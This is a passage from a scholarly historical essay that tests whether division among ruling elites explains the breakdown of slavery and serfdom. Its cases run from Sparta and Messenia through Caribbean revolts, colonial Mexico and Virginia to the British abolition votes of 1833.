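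Hawkins, drawing on Plutarch, also describes two plots inside the city. Some 200 soldiers, probably inferiors, took part in one, and full citizens organized the other. Meanwhile, many of the perioikoi and helots Sparta had conscripted deserted. These were splits, but they happened with an enemy army a few miles away, and both plots failed. The Thebans never took Sparta, but they moved on to Messenia and set up an independent state there, and Sparta lost a third of its territory, more than half its farmland and most of its helots.

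Messenia's freedom seems to have depended on intervention by an outside power. Sparta's citizens had been few for decades, and Cinadon had shown how much other people hated them, yet Messenia stayed in bondage. It became free within months of the Theban army's arrival.

The fall in citizen numbers probably helps to explain both Sparta's defeat at Leuctra and its failure to recover. Aristotle wrote that the city sank under a single defeat and that "the want of men was their ruin". The Athenians had held a fort at Pylos, on the coast of Messenia, from 425 BC and encouraged helots to desert, but they did not free the country. Sparta then had more citizens and an army that nobody would readily meet on land.

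The same shrunken citizen body ruled helots in Messenia, west of Mount Taygetus, and in Laconia, to the east, and there was unrest in both regions after Leuctra. In Messenia the Thebans established a new state, and Spartan rule ended. They withdrew from Laconia, where Kennell finds helots still working for Spartan masters well over a century later. This is hard to reconcile with a model in which having too few citizens leads to loss of control. The Messenians had Theban support, and they also thought of themselves as a separate people, which the Laconian helots did not. But neither the number of citizens nor their unity can explain why only Messenia became free.

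### Too few citizens or too little cohesion

Sparta's citizen body shrank partly because citizens excluded one another and partly because of earthquake, war and small families. Only the exclusions could count as a failure of cohesion. No ancient source records how many men lost their rights and how many died or were never born, so nobody can determine how much of the decline came from exclusion.

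Ober and Weingast's estimates allow a rough calculation of how the loss of citizens affected Sparta's strength. If adult men made up the same share of the perioikoi as of the Spartiates, there were about 14,000 perioikic men alongside 9,000 citizens, or 23,000 free men. If the citizens then fell to 1,300 and all the missing ones had died, about 15,000 free men remained. The number of citizens fell by six-sevenths, but the number of free men fell by a third at most, and by less if many of the missing citizens were inferiors who still served.

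In the inequality used earlier, R, the number of armed free people, shrank much less than the citizen lists suggest. The greater danger was a fall in c, the share of them who would act together. On this view, Sparta slowly lost cohesion as more of its army came to consist of men with little to gain from helotage.

The argument is reasonable, but the weakness it describes stayed hidden for a long time. Perioikoi and inferiors mostly kept fighting for Sparta for nearly thirty years after Cinadon's death, and deserted in large numbers only when there was a foreign army they could defect to.

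### Agis, Cleomenes and Nabis

In the third century BC, unlike the fourth, Sparta's rulers struggled openly among themselves. Agis IV, who became king in about 244, proposed to cancel debts and divide the land into 4,500 lots for Spartans and 15,000 for perioikoi. He also planned to replenish the citizen body with suitable perioikoi and foreigners. The rich rallied behind the other king, Leonidas, and according to Plutarch the council of elders rejected the plan by one vote. Agis's party deposed Leonidas, threw out the ephors and burned the mortgage records. The reform then stalled because Agis's uncle, a great landowner deep in debt, had persuaded him to cancel the debts first and divide the land later. Leonidas returned, and in 241 Agis's enemies put him to death.

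Agis offered the helots nothing. Kennell observes that no Spartan reformer seems to have thought of using them to rebuild the citizen body, though they were by far the largest source of men.

Cleomenes III went further, seizing power from the ephors in 227 and redistributing the land. In 223 or 222, facing an invasion from Macedon, he sold 6,000 helots their freedom at five minae each, which raised 500 talents, and armed 2,000 of them. Although he had broken with the rich, he freed the helots because of the war, as the authorities had done in 370. He had controlled Sparta for about four years without making such an offer. The Macedonians beat him at Sellasia in 222, and what became of the freed men is unknown.

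Nabis, who ruled from about 207 to 192, exiled rich citizens, gave land to the poor, freed slaves and made citizens of his mercenaries. Most modern historians say that he freed the helots. Kennell disagrees, because the ancient accounts refer only to slaves, and by then Sparta also had ordinary slaves, whom owners could buy and sell. When the Romans attacked in 195, Nabis had helots beaten to death on suspicion of planning to desert to them. The geographer Strabo says that helots were the first to go over to Rome. Neither report fits a ruler who had freed the helots, so Kennell's reading seems better. At most, Nabis sought support from people outside the old elite, but not from the helots, who were the largest such group.

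The struggles of this period gave the helots several chances to revolt while their masters were divided. In the decade after Cleomenes fell, Spartan factions exiled and massacred one another, but Kennell finds no helot revolt in those years. Fewer than ten ancient passages mention helots at all in these centuries, so the lack of a recorded revolt is weak evidence that none happened. Strabo writes that helotage lasted almost until the Roman domination. If he is right, it continued after Agis, Cleomenes and probably Nabis.

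## How the claim fares across many revolts

Saint-Domingue, the United States and Sparta are famous because their rulers lost control, but historians cannot tell what causes a collapse by studying only collapses. Most ruling groups quarrel badly at some point. In an invented example, historians examine 200 decades in the history of various slave colonies. The masters were divided in 100 of those decades, and slavery broke down in five of the divided decades and five of the others. Division therefore made no difference. Yet someone who studied only the ten breakdowns would find a bitter quarrel in half of them and could tell a convincing story about each. A fair test must also include cases in which divided masters kept their slaves and cases in which united masters lost them.

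Records of such cases are patchy, and slaveholders wrote most of them. McKeown (2011), in *Resistance among chattel slaves in the classical Greek world*, warns that how much resistance appears in owners' records may not reflect how important it was. Very large revolts are also scarce, although Vujcic (2023) thinks they are slightly less rare in world history than Finley claimed.

### Genovese's conditions and the quiet low country

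Genovese's *From Rebellion to Revolution* (1979), the best-known general account of what favoured revolt, lists eight conditions without ranking them, including division in the ruling class. Genovese distrusted models because he thought slaves anywhere might take up arms at any time. The book has also been applied outside the Americas; Hodkinson notes that the ancient historian Paul Cartledge drew on it to explain why Messenian helots could revolt when other slaves in Greece did not.

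Genovese's idea of a divided ruling class is broader than a split as defined here, because it includes wars between slaveholding powers. In peacetime, Caribbean slaveholders helped one another. The Danes would probably have lost the island of St John to their slaves in 1733 if French troops had not come from Martinique. In wartime, Genovese writes, the French incited slaves held by the British, the British incited those held by the Spanish, and the Spanish incited those held by the French. Palmares, the largest community of runaways in Brazil, grew while the Dutch and Portuguese were fighting over the north-east, and held out until 1695. These wars were between separate ruling groups, so they are better evidence that outside powers mattered than that cohesion did.

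In his review for The New York Review of Books, Winthrop Jordan, a historian of slavery and race, noted that the Carolina and Georgia low country met most of the conditions on the list, yet had hardly any revolts. Jordan did not count Denmark Vesey's plot of 1822 as an exception because it was based in the city of Charleston, where conditions were very different.

The low country's quiet is less puzzling if cohesion matters most. Jordan himself says that southern slaveholders mostly felt they had common interests, so the low country lacked the division among slaveholders that the claim ranks as the most important condition for revolt. But a white majority also surrounded the district, as Genovese points out, and the federal army stood in reserve. Either cohesion or troops could therefore have prevented revolt, and this case does not show which did.

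Genovese also found that false reports of dissension among the whites set off revolts as readily as true ones, which is more useful for telling revolt from breakdown. David Geggus, writing in Klooster and Oostindie's volume on Curaçao, counts more than twenty revolts and conspiracies between 1789 and the early 1830s in which slaves believed, as in Saint-Domingue, that their masters were defying a law in the slaves' favour. Governments usually were discussing reform, and planters were objecting loudly, but the law did not exist and nobody in authority was about to take the slaves' side.

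These rumours come close to an experiment, because slaves acted on a division that was much smaller than they thought and then met masters who held together. In Barbados in 1816, more than 4,000 slaves rebelled, and the authorities killed 120 and executed 144. Believing that the rulers are divided can therefore be enough to start a revolt, but winning one seems to require a real division or some other weakness in the regime.

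### What Geggus's list can show

Geggus has compiled a list of about 180 slave revolts and conspiracies in the Americas from 1776 to 1848. It comes closest to a broad sample, although he calls it a minimum. Brazil has 27 entries and the United States 25, and he attributes the similar counts to the United States having more newspapers. The list also undercounts Cuban revolts. Another historian, Alain Yacou, put their number at about sixty between 1833 and 1843 alone, but gave no details. Frightened investigators may have imagined some of the conspiracies, and Vesey's is among those in dispute.

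Geggus's list also leaves out risings that free people led, such as those on Grenada and St Vincent in 1795, because free rebels had weapons and organization that slaves lacked. This is sensible for a study of slaves, but it removes several of the conflicts in which free people were most openly at war with one another, so the list probably understates the effect of division among them.

Only eight or nine of the revolts involved 1,000 slaves or more. The entries that reach that size, counting one doubtful case, are these.

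| Revolt | Slaves involved | Conditions beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Domingue, 1791–93 | Over 100,000 | Free population at war with itself, garrison cut | Slavery ended in 1793 |
| Guadeloupe, 1793 | Perhaps 1,000, including some free people | White radicals against conservatives | Revolt failed |
| Curaçao, 1795 | About 2,000 | Pro-French against anti-French colonists | Revolt failed within weeks |
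| Curaçao, 1800 | Most of the island's slaves | French invasion, with some Dutch support | British and American forces restored order |
| Barbados, 1816 | Over 4,000 | Garrison reduced | Revolt failed |
| Demerara, 1823 | Up to 12,000 | Garrison reduced | Revolt failed |
| Jamaica, 1831 | 18,000 to 60,000 | Garrison reduced | Revolt failed |
| Martinique, 1848 | Thousands | Paris had already decreed emancipation | Freedom about three months early |
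| St Croix, 1848 | 8,000 | Denmark had already promised freedom for 1859 | Freedom eleven years early |

The table supports Geggus's view that the French Revolution helped slaves to rebel by dividing the free. Four of the nine revolts came when the free were fighting or bitterly at odds, and all four happened within ten years of 1791. The table gives less support to the claim about breakdown, because three of those four revolts failed.

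The August 1795 revolt on Curaçao failed even though the French occupation of the Netherlands had divided the colonists over whether to support the old order or the new. About one in six of the island's roughly 12,000 slaves joined the revolt. Their leader, Tula, argued that the French abolition of slavery now applied on Curaçao too. Slaves in Demerara, on the South American mainland, also rose in 1795, during a conflict between pro-French and anti-French colonists. In both places the slaves fought both factions, neither of which wanted them as allies. On Curaçao, the authorities put down the revolt with free black and coloured militias and loyal slaves.

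### Troops as a rival explanation

The same chapter contains the best evidence for a competing view, that slaves paid more attention to the size of the garrison than to their masters' quarrels. Geggus attributes the scarcity of slave revolts in the British Caribbean during the wars with France to the exceptionally large garrisons Britain kept there. Revolt might have been expected in Jamaica in the 1790s, because Saint-Domingue was nearby and news from there arrived quickly. Jamaican slaves were singing about the Saint-Domingue revolt by September 1791. Yet the list has a suspected plot on Jamaica's north coast at the end of that year and then nothing for the island until June 1803. (The Maroons of Trelawny, a community descended from runaways, fought the British in 1795, but Geggus does not count them because they were born free.)

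In Cuba the war had the opposite effect on troop numbers. Enemy ships made it hard for Spain to send reinforcements, so garrisons shrank and resistance increased. Resistance fell when reinforcements arrived, as they did in 1799–1803 and 1813–1824. The counts below cover the Cuban entries on the list and treat the years around those two periods as the weaker ones.

| Years | Garrison | Revolts and conspiracies | Average per year |
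|---|---|---|---|
| 1795–1798 | Weaker | 8 | 2.0 |
| 1799–1803 | Reinforced | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1804–1812 | Weaker | 8 | 0.9 |
| 1813–1824 | Reinforced | 4 | 0.3 |

The numbers are small, and five of the incidents in the third row date from 1812 and may belong to one movement. But the rate of incidents was more than three times as high with weak garrisons as with strong ones. Splits within the elite don't easily explain this pattern, since the Cuban planters weren't fighting one another in 1798 or making peace in 1799. The three great British Caribbean revolts, of 1816, 1823 and 1831, also followed recent cuts in the local garrison. So did the Saint-Domingue rising, though factional conflict had helped to remove the troops there.

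This evidence shows when slaves tried to revolt, and much less about when they won. Troop cuts came before the three British revolts, but the planters, the militia and the remaining soldiers defeated all three. The fall in T, the number of outside troops in the earlier inequality, brought the regimes nearer the threshold but not past it. A reduced garrison that could still call on united colonists was enough to keep control. If the comparison favours either explanation for breakdown, it favours cohesion, but only slightly, because it includes only one case of forced breakdown.

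### Drought and royal authority in colonial Mexico

The most systematic test of whether divided elites let revolts grow comes from a study of peasants rather than slaves. *When State Building Backfires* (Garfias and Sellars 2018) examines villages in colonial Mexico, where the Spanish Crown relied on local notables to keep order.

Villagers rebel when

β − τ·p > ω

β is what they gain by rebelling, τ is the cost if the local elite puts them down, p is the chance they give to that happening, and ω is what they lose by leaving their fields. A drought lowers ω, because there is little crop to lose. Let β be 10 and τ be 8, again with invented numbers. In a normal year, with ω at 6, villagers rebel only if they think the chance of repression is below one half. In a drought, with ω at 4, they will accept anything below three-quarters.

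A member of the elite stays with the government when

θ − μ·q > −π·s

Here θ is his loyalty, μ is what he loses by suppressing a revolt, q is the chance of a revolt, s is the chance that the government survives, and π is the punishment for deserting it if it does. Suppose θ is 1, μ is 6, q is one half and π is 4. The left side is then −2. If the government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, the right side is −3.6 and he keeps order. If it has a 30 per cent chance, the right side is −1.2 and he stands aside. Villagers who guess that he will stand aside have more reason to rebel, which gives him still more reason to do so.

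The two political scientists then matched a reconstructed index of soil moisture to records of uprisings in 29 districts of central Mexico from 1680 onward. Before 1808, a district had about a 2.4 per cent chance of an uprising in any year. That chance rose by 1.6 percentage points in a year that was drier by one standard deviation of the index. These were mostly village uprisings that lasted a day or two. A famine in 1785–86 killed more than 85,000 people in the Bajío, a prosperous region north-west of Mexico City, but no large revolt followed.

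In 1808 Napoleon invaded Spain and removed its king, and a group of Spaniards in Mexico City overthrew the viceroy. The maize crop also failed that year. From then until 1821, an equally dry year raised the chance of an uprising by 5 to 13 percentage points. The war of independence began in 1810 with a revolt that started in the Bajío, where the priest Miguel Hidalgo led tens of thousands of peasants.

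The change after 1808 is less certain than it appears from those figures. It rests on fourteen years of data, and Garfias and Sellars can distinguish it statistically from no change in only one of their two versions, and only weakly. The events of 1808 also both weakened the state and divided the people who ran it, so the change combines two effects that must be separated to test the claim about cohesion.

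Their other comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of elite division. Until 1776 the Crown let private bidders or groups of merchants collect the sales tax in many districts. A reform then took this income away from them. A generation later, in the war of independence, insurgents were active in about a third of the districts where royal officials had always collected the tax, compared with about 59 per cent of those where an individual had lost a tax contract and about 64 per cent of those where a group had. The districts differed from the start, because bidders had wanted the richer ones, but the gap was about as large among the 83 districts where the researchers could allow for earlier tax revenue. This supports the view, stated in the abstract of the published version of *When State Building Backfires*, that revolts spread more easily where local elites had less reason to enforce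 order.

Hidalgo still lost within a year. The historian John Tutino, whom Garfias and Sellars quote, called the insurgents' opportunity "a deadly illusion". Hidalgo and the other leaders were marginal members of the provincial elite, and the great landowners and officials united against the mass rising. The Mexican villagers took a few disaffected notables for a divided ruling class. They made the same mistake as the slaves who believed that a king had freed them, and suffered as much for it.

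### Sorting the cases

Slavery survived many splits among slaveholders. The American Revolution divided them into Patriots, who fought the British army, and Loyalists, who sided with it. In 1775 Lord Dunmore, the royal governor of Virginia, offered freedom to Patriots' slaves who would fight for the king. Thousands of slaves escaped during the war, but the British, who had sought their help, lost and withdrew. Geggus judges that this revolution affected slavery less than any other Atlantic revolution did. Northern states with few slaves began to abolish slavery, but the plantation South kept it.

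The English Civil War reached Barbados in 1650, when Royalist planters took over the island and drove out leading supporters of Parliament. A parliamentary fleet blockaded them the following year, and they surrendered early in 1652 after one of their own colonels changed sides with his regiment. The slaves did not revolt, but this is a weaker test of the claim than it seems, because whites probably still outnumbered slaves at the time. Richard Ligon, an Englishman who lived on the island in the late 1640s, thought the slaves stayed quiet because they could not get weapons, lived in terror, and came from many parts of Africa and did not share a language.

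Brazil separated from Portugal in 1821–1823 without a major slave revolt, even though Brazilians and Portuguese were fighting in Bahia, a province with a long history of slave revolts. João Reis, a historian of those revolts, thinks the war discouraged slaves from rebelling because it put so many men under arms. Geggus finds more generally that war seldom helped slaves to rebel unless one side encouraged them. The Portuguese did so in Bahia in December 1822, and more than fifty slaves died. Royalists encouraged slaves to rebel on a far larger scale in Venezuela between 1811 and 1813, but slavery lasted there, much weakened, until 1854.

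Jamaica in 1760 is the standard example of masters who stayed united. At Easter, slaves led by Tacky seized muskets and powder from a fort in the parish of St Mary, and a bigger rising broke out in the west of the island some weeks later. Militia, regular soldiers, sailors and Maroons fought the rebels into the next year. About sixty whites died, and some 500 slaves were killed in the fighting, killed themselves or were executed.

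Outside the Americas, Syracuse fits the claim best. Herodotus reports that early in the fifth century BC the common people of this Greek city in Sicily joined with the serfs, the Kyllyrioi, and drove out the landowners. Gelon, the ruler of a neighbouring city, brought the landowners back in about 485. Nobody knows whether the serfs went back to work for them.

At Argos, by contrast, the masters lost control because war had killed so many of them, not because they had quarrelled. The Spartans destroyed the Argive army at Sepeia in about 494 BC, killing 6,000 men by Herodotus's count. He says that slaves then ran the city until the sons of the dead grew up and expelled them. Aristotle says that the Argives admitted some of their dependent neighbours as citizens, and he may be describing the same people in less insulting terms.

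The Zanj, mostly East African slaves who cleared salt from the marshes of southern Iraq, rose in 869. For most of the previous decade, rival troops at Samarra, the Abbasid capital, had been installing and murdering caliphs. The rebels sacked Basra in 871 and built their own capital. They held out while the government was fighting other enemies, but lost their capital in 883, after al-Muwaffaq, the caliph's brother, had brought the army under one command and turned it on them. Division among the rulers seems to have helped the revolt last, as it did in Saint-Domingue, but the Abbasids reunited in time to defeat it.

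Cretan cities often fought one another, and Aristotle complains that the notables within them were constantly forming factions and suspending the magistrates. Yet the Cretan serfs stayed quiet while the helots and the serfs of Thessaly kept rebelling. He suggests that the Cretan cities, even when at war, never allied with each other's rebellious serfs because every city had serfs of its own. Sparta's neighbours did not have this reason to avoid allying with rebellious helots.

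| | Slavery or serfdom broke down | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Split beforehand** | Saint-Domingue; United States, 1861–65; Syracuse | American Revolution; Barbados, 1650–52; Martinique, 1790–91; Curaçao, 1795–1800; Demerara, 1795; Venezuela, 1811–13; Brazil, 1821–23; the Zanj revolt; Crete |
| **No split beforehand** | Messenia, 370/369 BC; Argos, for a generation | Helot revolt of the 460s BC; St John, 1733; Jamaica, 1760; Barbados, 1816; Demerara, 1823; Jamaica, 1831 |

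Guadeloupe is missing because slavery ended there by decree from Paris in 1794 and came back in 1802.

A split among the masters was clearly not sufficient to end bondage, since nine of the twelve revolts in the top row left it in place. A split was not necessary either, since Messenia and Argos both broke away, at least for a time, from masters who had not turned on one another. In both cases a foreign army had first beaten the masters in battle, so outside force can have the effect that the claim attributes to division. Outside force also mattered on St John, where foreign troops saved a united ruling group that was losing.

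Breakdown happened in a quarter of the cases in each row, three of twelve and two of eight, but this doesn't show that division made no difference, because the bottom right-hand cell is missing most of its cases. Jamaica had slavery for almost 180 years under British rule, and nearly all of those years belong in that cell, as do most years in most colonies. Historians write about revolts, and rarely about decades in which the masters agreed and nothing happened. Splits that came to nothing are missing too, but there must have been far fewer of them. If the missing cases were included, breakdown would almost certainly be more common after a split than without one, though how much more common is unknown.

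The top row also suggests that a split was dangerous when one side took the enslaved as allies in large numbers and won at least the decisive round, as happened in Saint-Domingue, the United States and Syracuse. On Curaçao and in Demerara neither faction wanted them as allies, and in the American Revolution the side that did lost. If this is right, lapsed patrols and idle militias were seldom enough by themselves, and masters had most to fear from a rival who could defeat them and would free their slaves. Three cases are too few to establish this rule, and it comes from the same cases it explains. Venezuela fits it poorly, because both sides there recruited slaves and the winners still took decades to abolish slavery.

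### Whether any defeat can be called a split

A sceptic will say the top row proves nothing, because losing sides always contain deserters and people who blame one another. Perioikoi deserted Sparta in 370, and the generals who abandoned the French in 1802 could be counted as a faction. With enough ingenuity, one could classify every breakdown as a top-row case.

Requiring that a division predate the loss of control removes most of that freedom, which is why Messenia is in the bottom row. The other safeguard is to apply the same standard to regimes that survived. Jamaica's planters and merchants quarrelled bitterly in the 1750s. Governor Charles Knowles moved the capital from Spanish Town to Kingston in 1755, which pleased the merchants and angered the planters, and London reversed the move in 1758. If Tacky's revolt had succeeded two years later, histories of it would surely open with this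 quarrel. But planters and merchants both turned out when the alarm came, so the quarrel does not count as a split, and it would not have counted if they had lost. Ideally, the person judging whether a ruling group was divided would not know how the revolt ended, but nobody seems to have tried this for slave revolts.

It is harder to decide who belongs to the ruling group, because the men who did the fighting often came from outside it. A Maroon shot Tacky. Graham's *A Descent into Hellshire* reports that the Jamaican planters who pursued runaways in the Hellshire Hills in 1819 relied heavily on free and enslaved people of colour, and above all on three parties of Maroons. If such helpers count as rulers whenever they desert and as subjects whenever they stay, the sceptic is right. They have to be classed the same way throughout, and men who were slaves until the masters needed them cannot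 sensibly be classed as rulers.

The 1772 rebellion in Surinam weakens the claim somewhat. Most of the planters fled to the capital, and the colony's own soldiers could not cope. The Dutch bought some 300 slaves from their owners, freed them and sent them into the forest, where they held the rebels until troops came from Europe. The Bush Negroes, descendants of runaways who had made peace with the colony some years before, probably sympathized with the rebels but kept to their treaties. Genovese thinks that if they had joined in, Surinam might have become an early Saint-Domingue. That outcome would not have required any greater division among the planters.

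## Whether resistance unites rulers or divides them

Enslaved people helped cause some of the divisions that weakened their masters. In Saint-Domingue, Galbaud and the commissioners quarreled over an alliance that Paris had adopted because of the slave revolt. At Fort Monroe, three fugitives made Union officers decide whether to return workers to the enemy. If resistance generally divided rulers in this way, it would be the deeper cause of slavery's end, and the rulers' loss of cohesion would be only an intermediate step.

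The objection works only if resistance usually divides rulers. There are good reasons to expect the opposite, since frightened people tend to close ranks.

### Fear of revolt as a reason to unite

In *Ordering Power*, the political scientist Dan Slater asks why elites acted together in some Southeast Asian dictatorships and not in others. He assumes that elites normally split into factions. In his account, they overcome these divisions through a *protection pact*, a broad coalition of elites who support a stronger state and tighter authoritarian control because they fear mass unrest. Elites form such a pact only if the danger to their property, privileges and physical safety seems permanent and unmanageable under looser arrangements.

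Under a protection pact, elites pay taxes and give up power to the state. Swamy, in a review of *Ordering Power*, contrasts this with a *provision pact*, in which the state wins elites' support with privileges and gains only limited power in return. Slater objects to explaining loyalty by such benefits because somebody must already be in charge to hand them out.

Slater's main example of a protection pact is Malaysia, where elites accepted direct taxes and a strong state after a post-war communist insurgency. But Swamy points out that Indonesia and the Philippines had serious communist insurgencies too. Slater argues that the Philippine insurgency was mostly rural and so did not threaten elites directly, yet Malaysia's was also largely rural. Swamy thinks it looks post hoc, and even circular, to judge that one threat was severe enough and the other was not. Aristotle's remark about Pharsalus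 is post hoc in the same way.

Rulers' fear of revolt could fade quickly in a slave colony, even though the constant danger should have held them in a permanent protection pact. Curaçao's colonists, who had been quarrelling over the French Revolution, crushed Tula's revolt of August 1795 within weeks. Klooster and Oostindie report that by late 1796 a military committee had carried out a coup on the island, with free people of colour taking part. Where rulers did stay united, they had usually written that unity into law.

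### What Virginia's planters gave poor whites

In 1676 Nathaniel Bacon, a well-born newcomer to Virginia, raised an army against the Indians and then turned it on the governor, William Berkeley. His men burned Jamestown, the capital. Bacon offered freedom to servants and slaves who joined him, and about eighty black men and twenty English servants were among the last rebels to give up their weapons.

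Virginia's rulers did not face an enslaved majority. In 1671 Berkeley had counted some 2,000 slaves and 6,000 white servants among 40,000 people. Rich planters had more to fear from the servants than from the slaves, because servants became free after a few years and often ended up armed, landless and angry.

Edmund Morgan argued in *American Slavery, American Freedom* (1975) that planters escaped this danger by replacing servants with African slaves, who never became free. But the poor whites already in the colony could still ally with the slaves. Morgan writes that the answer, "only gradually recognized", was racism, which would separate the two groups by "a screen of racial contempt" (quoted in Commonplace's *Americans on the James*).

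A Virginia law of 1691 banished white people who married across the colour line and made masters who freed a slave pay to send that person out of the colony. The code of 1705 forbade masters to whip a white Christian servant naked without a magistrate's order, and it entitled a male servant, once free, to ten bushels of corn, thirty shillings and a musket. It also required parish officers to seize any horses, cattle or hogs that slaves owned and sell them for the benefit of the poor. In 1723 free black men lost the vote. Planters gave up little under these laws, mainly the corn, the money and the musket, and most of the losses fell on slaves and free black people.

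Morgan's critics question both the timing and the motive of the turn to slavery. According to the Omohundro Institute's *Publications Overview* (2011), the historian John Coombs rejects the usual view that Virginians hardly invested in slaves until the mid-1670s, when the rebellion or a shortage of servants pushed them into it. He finds that investment came in several overlapping phases, which varied with wealth, place and need. The richest planters had started well before 1676. This weakens the link between the rebellion and the spread of slavery, though the racial laws could still have been a response to the danger Bacon had revealed.

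Theodore Allen, who wrote a long history of the same laws, thought Morgan made the process sound too accidental. In Allen's view, the planters deliberately created a privileged white race to police the slaves. He also rejected Morgan's claim that there were soon too few free poor whites to matter. That claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of Morgan's argument, because if poor whites were too few to matter, the planters had no need to win their loyalty.

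Historians disagree about who was fighting whom in Bacon's Rebellion. Rice (2019), in *Bacon's Rebellion in Indian Country*, describes a long search for the main divisions in Virginia, one of which may have been between different kinds of elite planters. If so, the rebellion began as a quarrel within the elite, and servants and slaves joined when one side needed men. The planters' later unity would then be partly a response to a danger they had created themselves.

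### Quotas of white men and laws of colour

Caribbean assemblies passed "deficiency laws" to keep up the number of white men. These laws required a planter to employ white men in proportion to his slaves and fined him for each man he was short. In eighteenth-century Jamaica the required ratio was often one white man to thirty slaves. The recruits served in the militia, so the laws were meant to raise R, the number of armed free people in the earlier inequality, more than the share of them who would act together.

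Planters had to hire enough white men to meet the quota or pay a fine, and many preferred the fine. The assembly came to rely on these fines as a tax. A planter who paid instead of hiring saved money but left the whole colony slightly weaker, much as a Spartan mess weakened Sparta when it expelled its poorest member. Free men of colour generally did not count towards the quota, although they could shoot as well as white men. *The Jamaica Slave Rebellion of 1831* (Reckord 1968) describes the whites of that year as a dwindling minority of some 30,000 among ten times as many slaves.

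Tacky's revolt of 1760 brought harsher laws. Burnard and Garrigus, in *The Horrible Lesson White Colonists Learned When Slaves Rebelled in Jamaica*, report that the colonists killed captured rebels with great cruelty, outlawed obeah, a spiritual practice of African origin, and began to make whiteness the chief qualification for civil status. In 1761 the assembly limited what a white person could leave to a black or mixed-race heir to £2,000. Many planters had children with enslaved or free women of colour and could no longer leave them an estate, which was a sacrifice for the planters and a far greater loss for the children.

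Burnard and Garrigus think the planters learned from 1760 that repression worked, and that Jamaica's racial laws anticipated those of Saint-Domingue. Such laws were much more dangerous in Saint-Domingue. In Jamaica in the 1760s whites far outnumbered free people of colour, so the colony lost few defenders by uniting whites and excluding free people of colour. In Saint-Domingue the policy excluded a far larger share of the colony's potential defenders. White solidarity, which the colonists had built as a defence against the slaves, became one of the causes of the split of 1791.

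### The Jamaican revolt of 1831

Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 but left slavery in place (Taylor 2020, *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33*). In April 1831 abolitionists in the House of Commons began a campaign for immediate emancipation. Between July and November, Reckord writes, white Jamaicans held protest meetings across the island at which speakers advocated armed revolt and discussed getting help from the United States. They also planned a governing body of delegates independent of the Crown. The newspapers printed the speeches, and the excitement reached the slaves.

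Samuel Sharpe, the slaves' most important leader, organized the rising through religious meetings that had developed around the mission churches. He wanted the slaves to stop work and establish a right to sell their labour for wages. A fire on the Kensington estate on 27 December signalled the start of the revolt, which spread through the western parishes. The rebels burned much property but mostly left alone whites who did not attack them. Fourteen whites died. The authorities said that 207 slaves had died in the fighting, a figure Reckord doubts, and the courts tried 626 more, of whom 312 were executed.

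The revolt united whites on the island, as Slater's theory predicts. The militia turned out, whites blamed the missionaries, and crowds destroyed their chapels. This unity hurt the planters in London. The Baptist and Wesleyan missionaries decided that they could work in Jamaica only if slavery ended, and they sent delegates to England. The delegates spoke at public meetings and told parliamentary committees that delay would bring more revolts. They helped convince Lord Howick, a junior minister at the Colonial Office, who drew up an emancipation plan that the Cabinet considered in January 1833.

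Howick was only one minister, and Reckord warned that the precise effect of the missionaries' threat on the government and the public had "yet to be established". Historians still disagree about what mattered most. In History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade* (2026), James Walvin emphasizes economic causes and Gelien Matthews the revolutionary conduct of the enslaved. An account published by the American Historical Association credits both unrest in the Caribbean and the popular movement in Britain. The electoral reform of 1832 also changed who sat in Parliament, so the revolt's separate effect is hard to identify from the order of events alone.

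### How members of Parliament voted

Leon-Ablan (2024) tries to isolate that effect by comparing constituencies in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*. Many slaveholders lived in Britain, and their later compensation claims show where they lived and in which colonies they held slaves. Some held slaves in colonies that had large revolts between 1823 and 1832, and others in quieter ones. If revolts turned owners against slavery, members of Parliament should have been more willing to support abolition where more of the local owners held slaves in colonies with large revolts.

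The main abolition bill passed its second reading unopposed, so Leon-Ablan uses seven earlier votes on its terms, all from June and July 1833. He counts a constituency as supporting abolition if one of its members took the abolitionist side at least once. For 192 borough constituencies in England and Wales he estimates

vote = α + β · ln(owners affected) + γ · (controls) + u

The controls include petitions against slavery, changes in sugar exports, the total number of local owners and whether the member owned slaves. In the main version β is 0.137, so doubling the number of affected owners raised the chance of an abolitionist vote by nine to ten percentage points. Across all constituencies, the revolts account for 37 to 43 votes, depending on the method. Only 89 constituencies voted for abolition by this measure, so the effect is very large. It is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence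 interval from about 5 votes to about 80.

The best check uses only Jamaica. The revolt of 1831 affected four north-western parishes, and owners of slaves there presumably resembled those with slaves elsewhere on the island. Constituencies with more owners of slaves in the four parishes were again more likely to vote for abolition. A comparison between colonies is less convincing. Jamaica and Guiana had large revolts and St Vincent had none, yet the estimate for St Vincent is slightly larger than Jamaica's. It does not differ clearly from zero, as the other two do, because it is less precise.

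Leon-Ablan attributes the votes to falling slave prices. Revolts destroyed property, cut exports and raised spending on security, so slaves in the affected colonies lost value. They were also hard to sell, because few people in Britain wanted Caribbean property and the government had nearly banned sales between colonies. Compensation of £20 million, about 5 per cent of Britain's annual output, gave owners an alternative to selling. The Marquess of Chandos, who chaired the planters' lobby, declared himself an abolitionist in early 1833 and later claimed payment for 379 slaves.

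The evidence on prices is thin. Jamaican slave prices fell after unrest in 1823–24, but the data come from sales of bankrupt estates and stop before 1831. A bigger difficulty is that an owner who wanted to be rid of his slaves at a good price should have opposed two of the proposals the members voted on. One of the seven votes was on Daniel O'Connell's amendment to require wages for the freed slaves, who under the government's plan would go on working for their old masters as "apprentices". Another appears to have been on a proposal to cut compensation from £20 million to £15 million.

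The pattern of votes may still be real. Candidates who had pledged to support abolition did no better in the exposed constituencies, so these places do not seem to have been more hostile to slavery already. The study gives fair evidence that revolts changed votes in Parliament, but much weaker evidence that they did so by making owners want to sell.

### Fugitives and the American states

Slaves who ran away to the northern states caused far more trouble than their small number would suggest. People in Boston did not have to take sides over a slave in Georgia until that person reached their city, because the law then required them to help send the person back.

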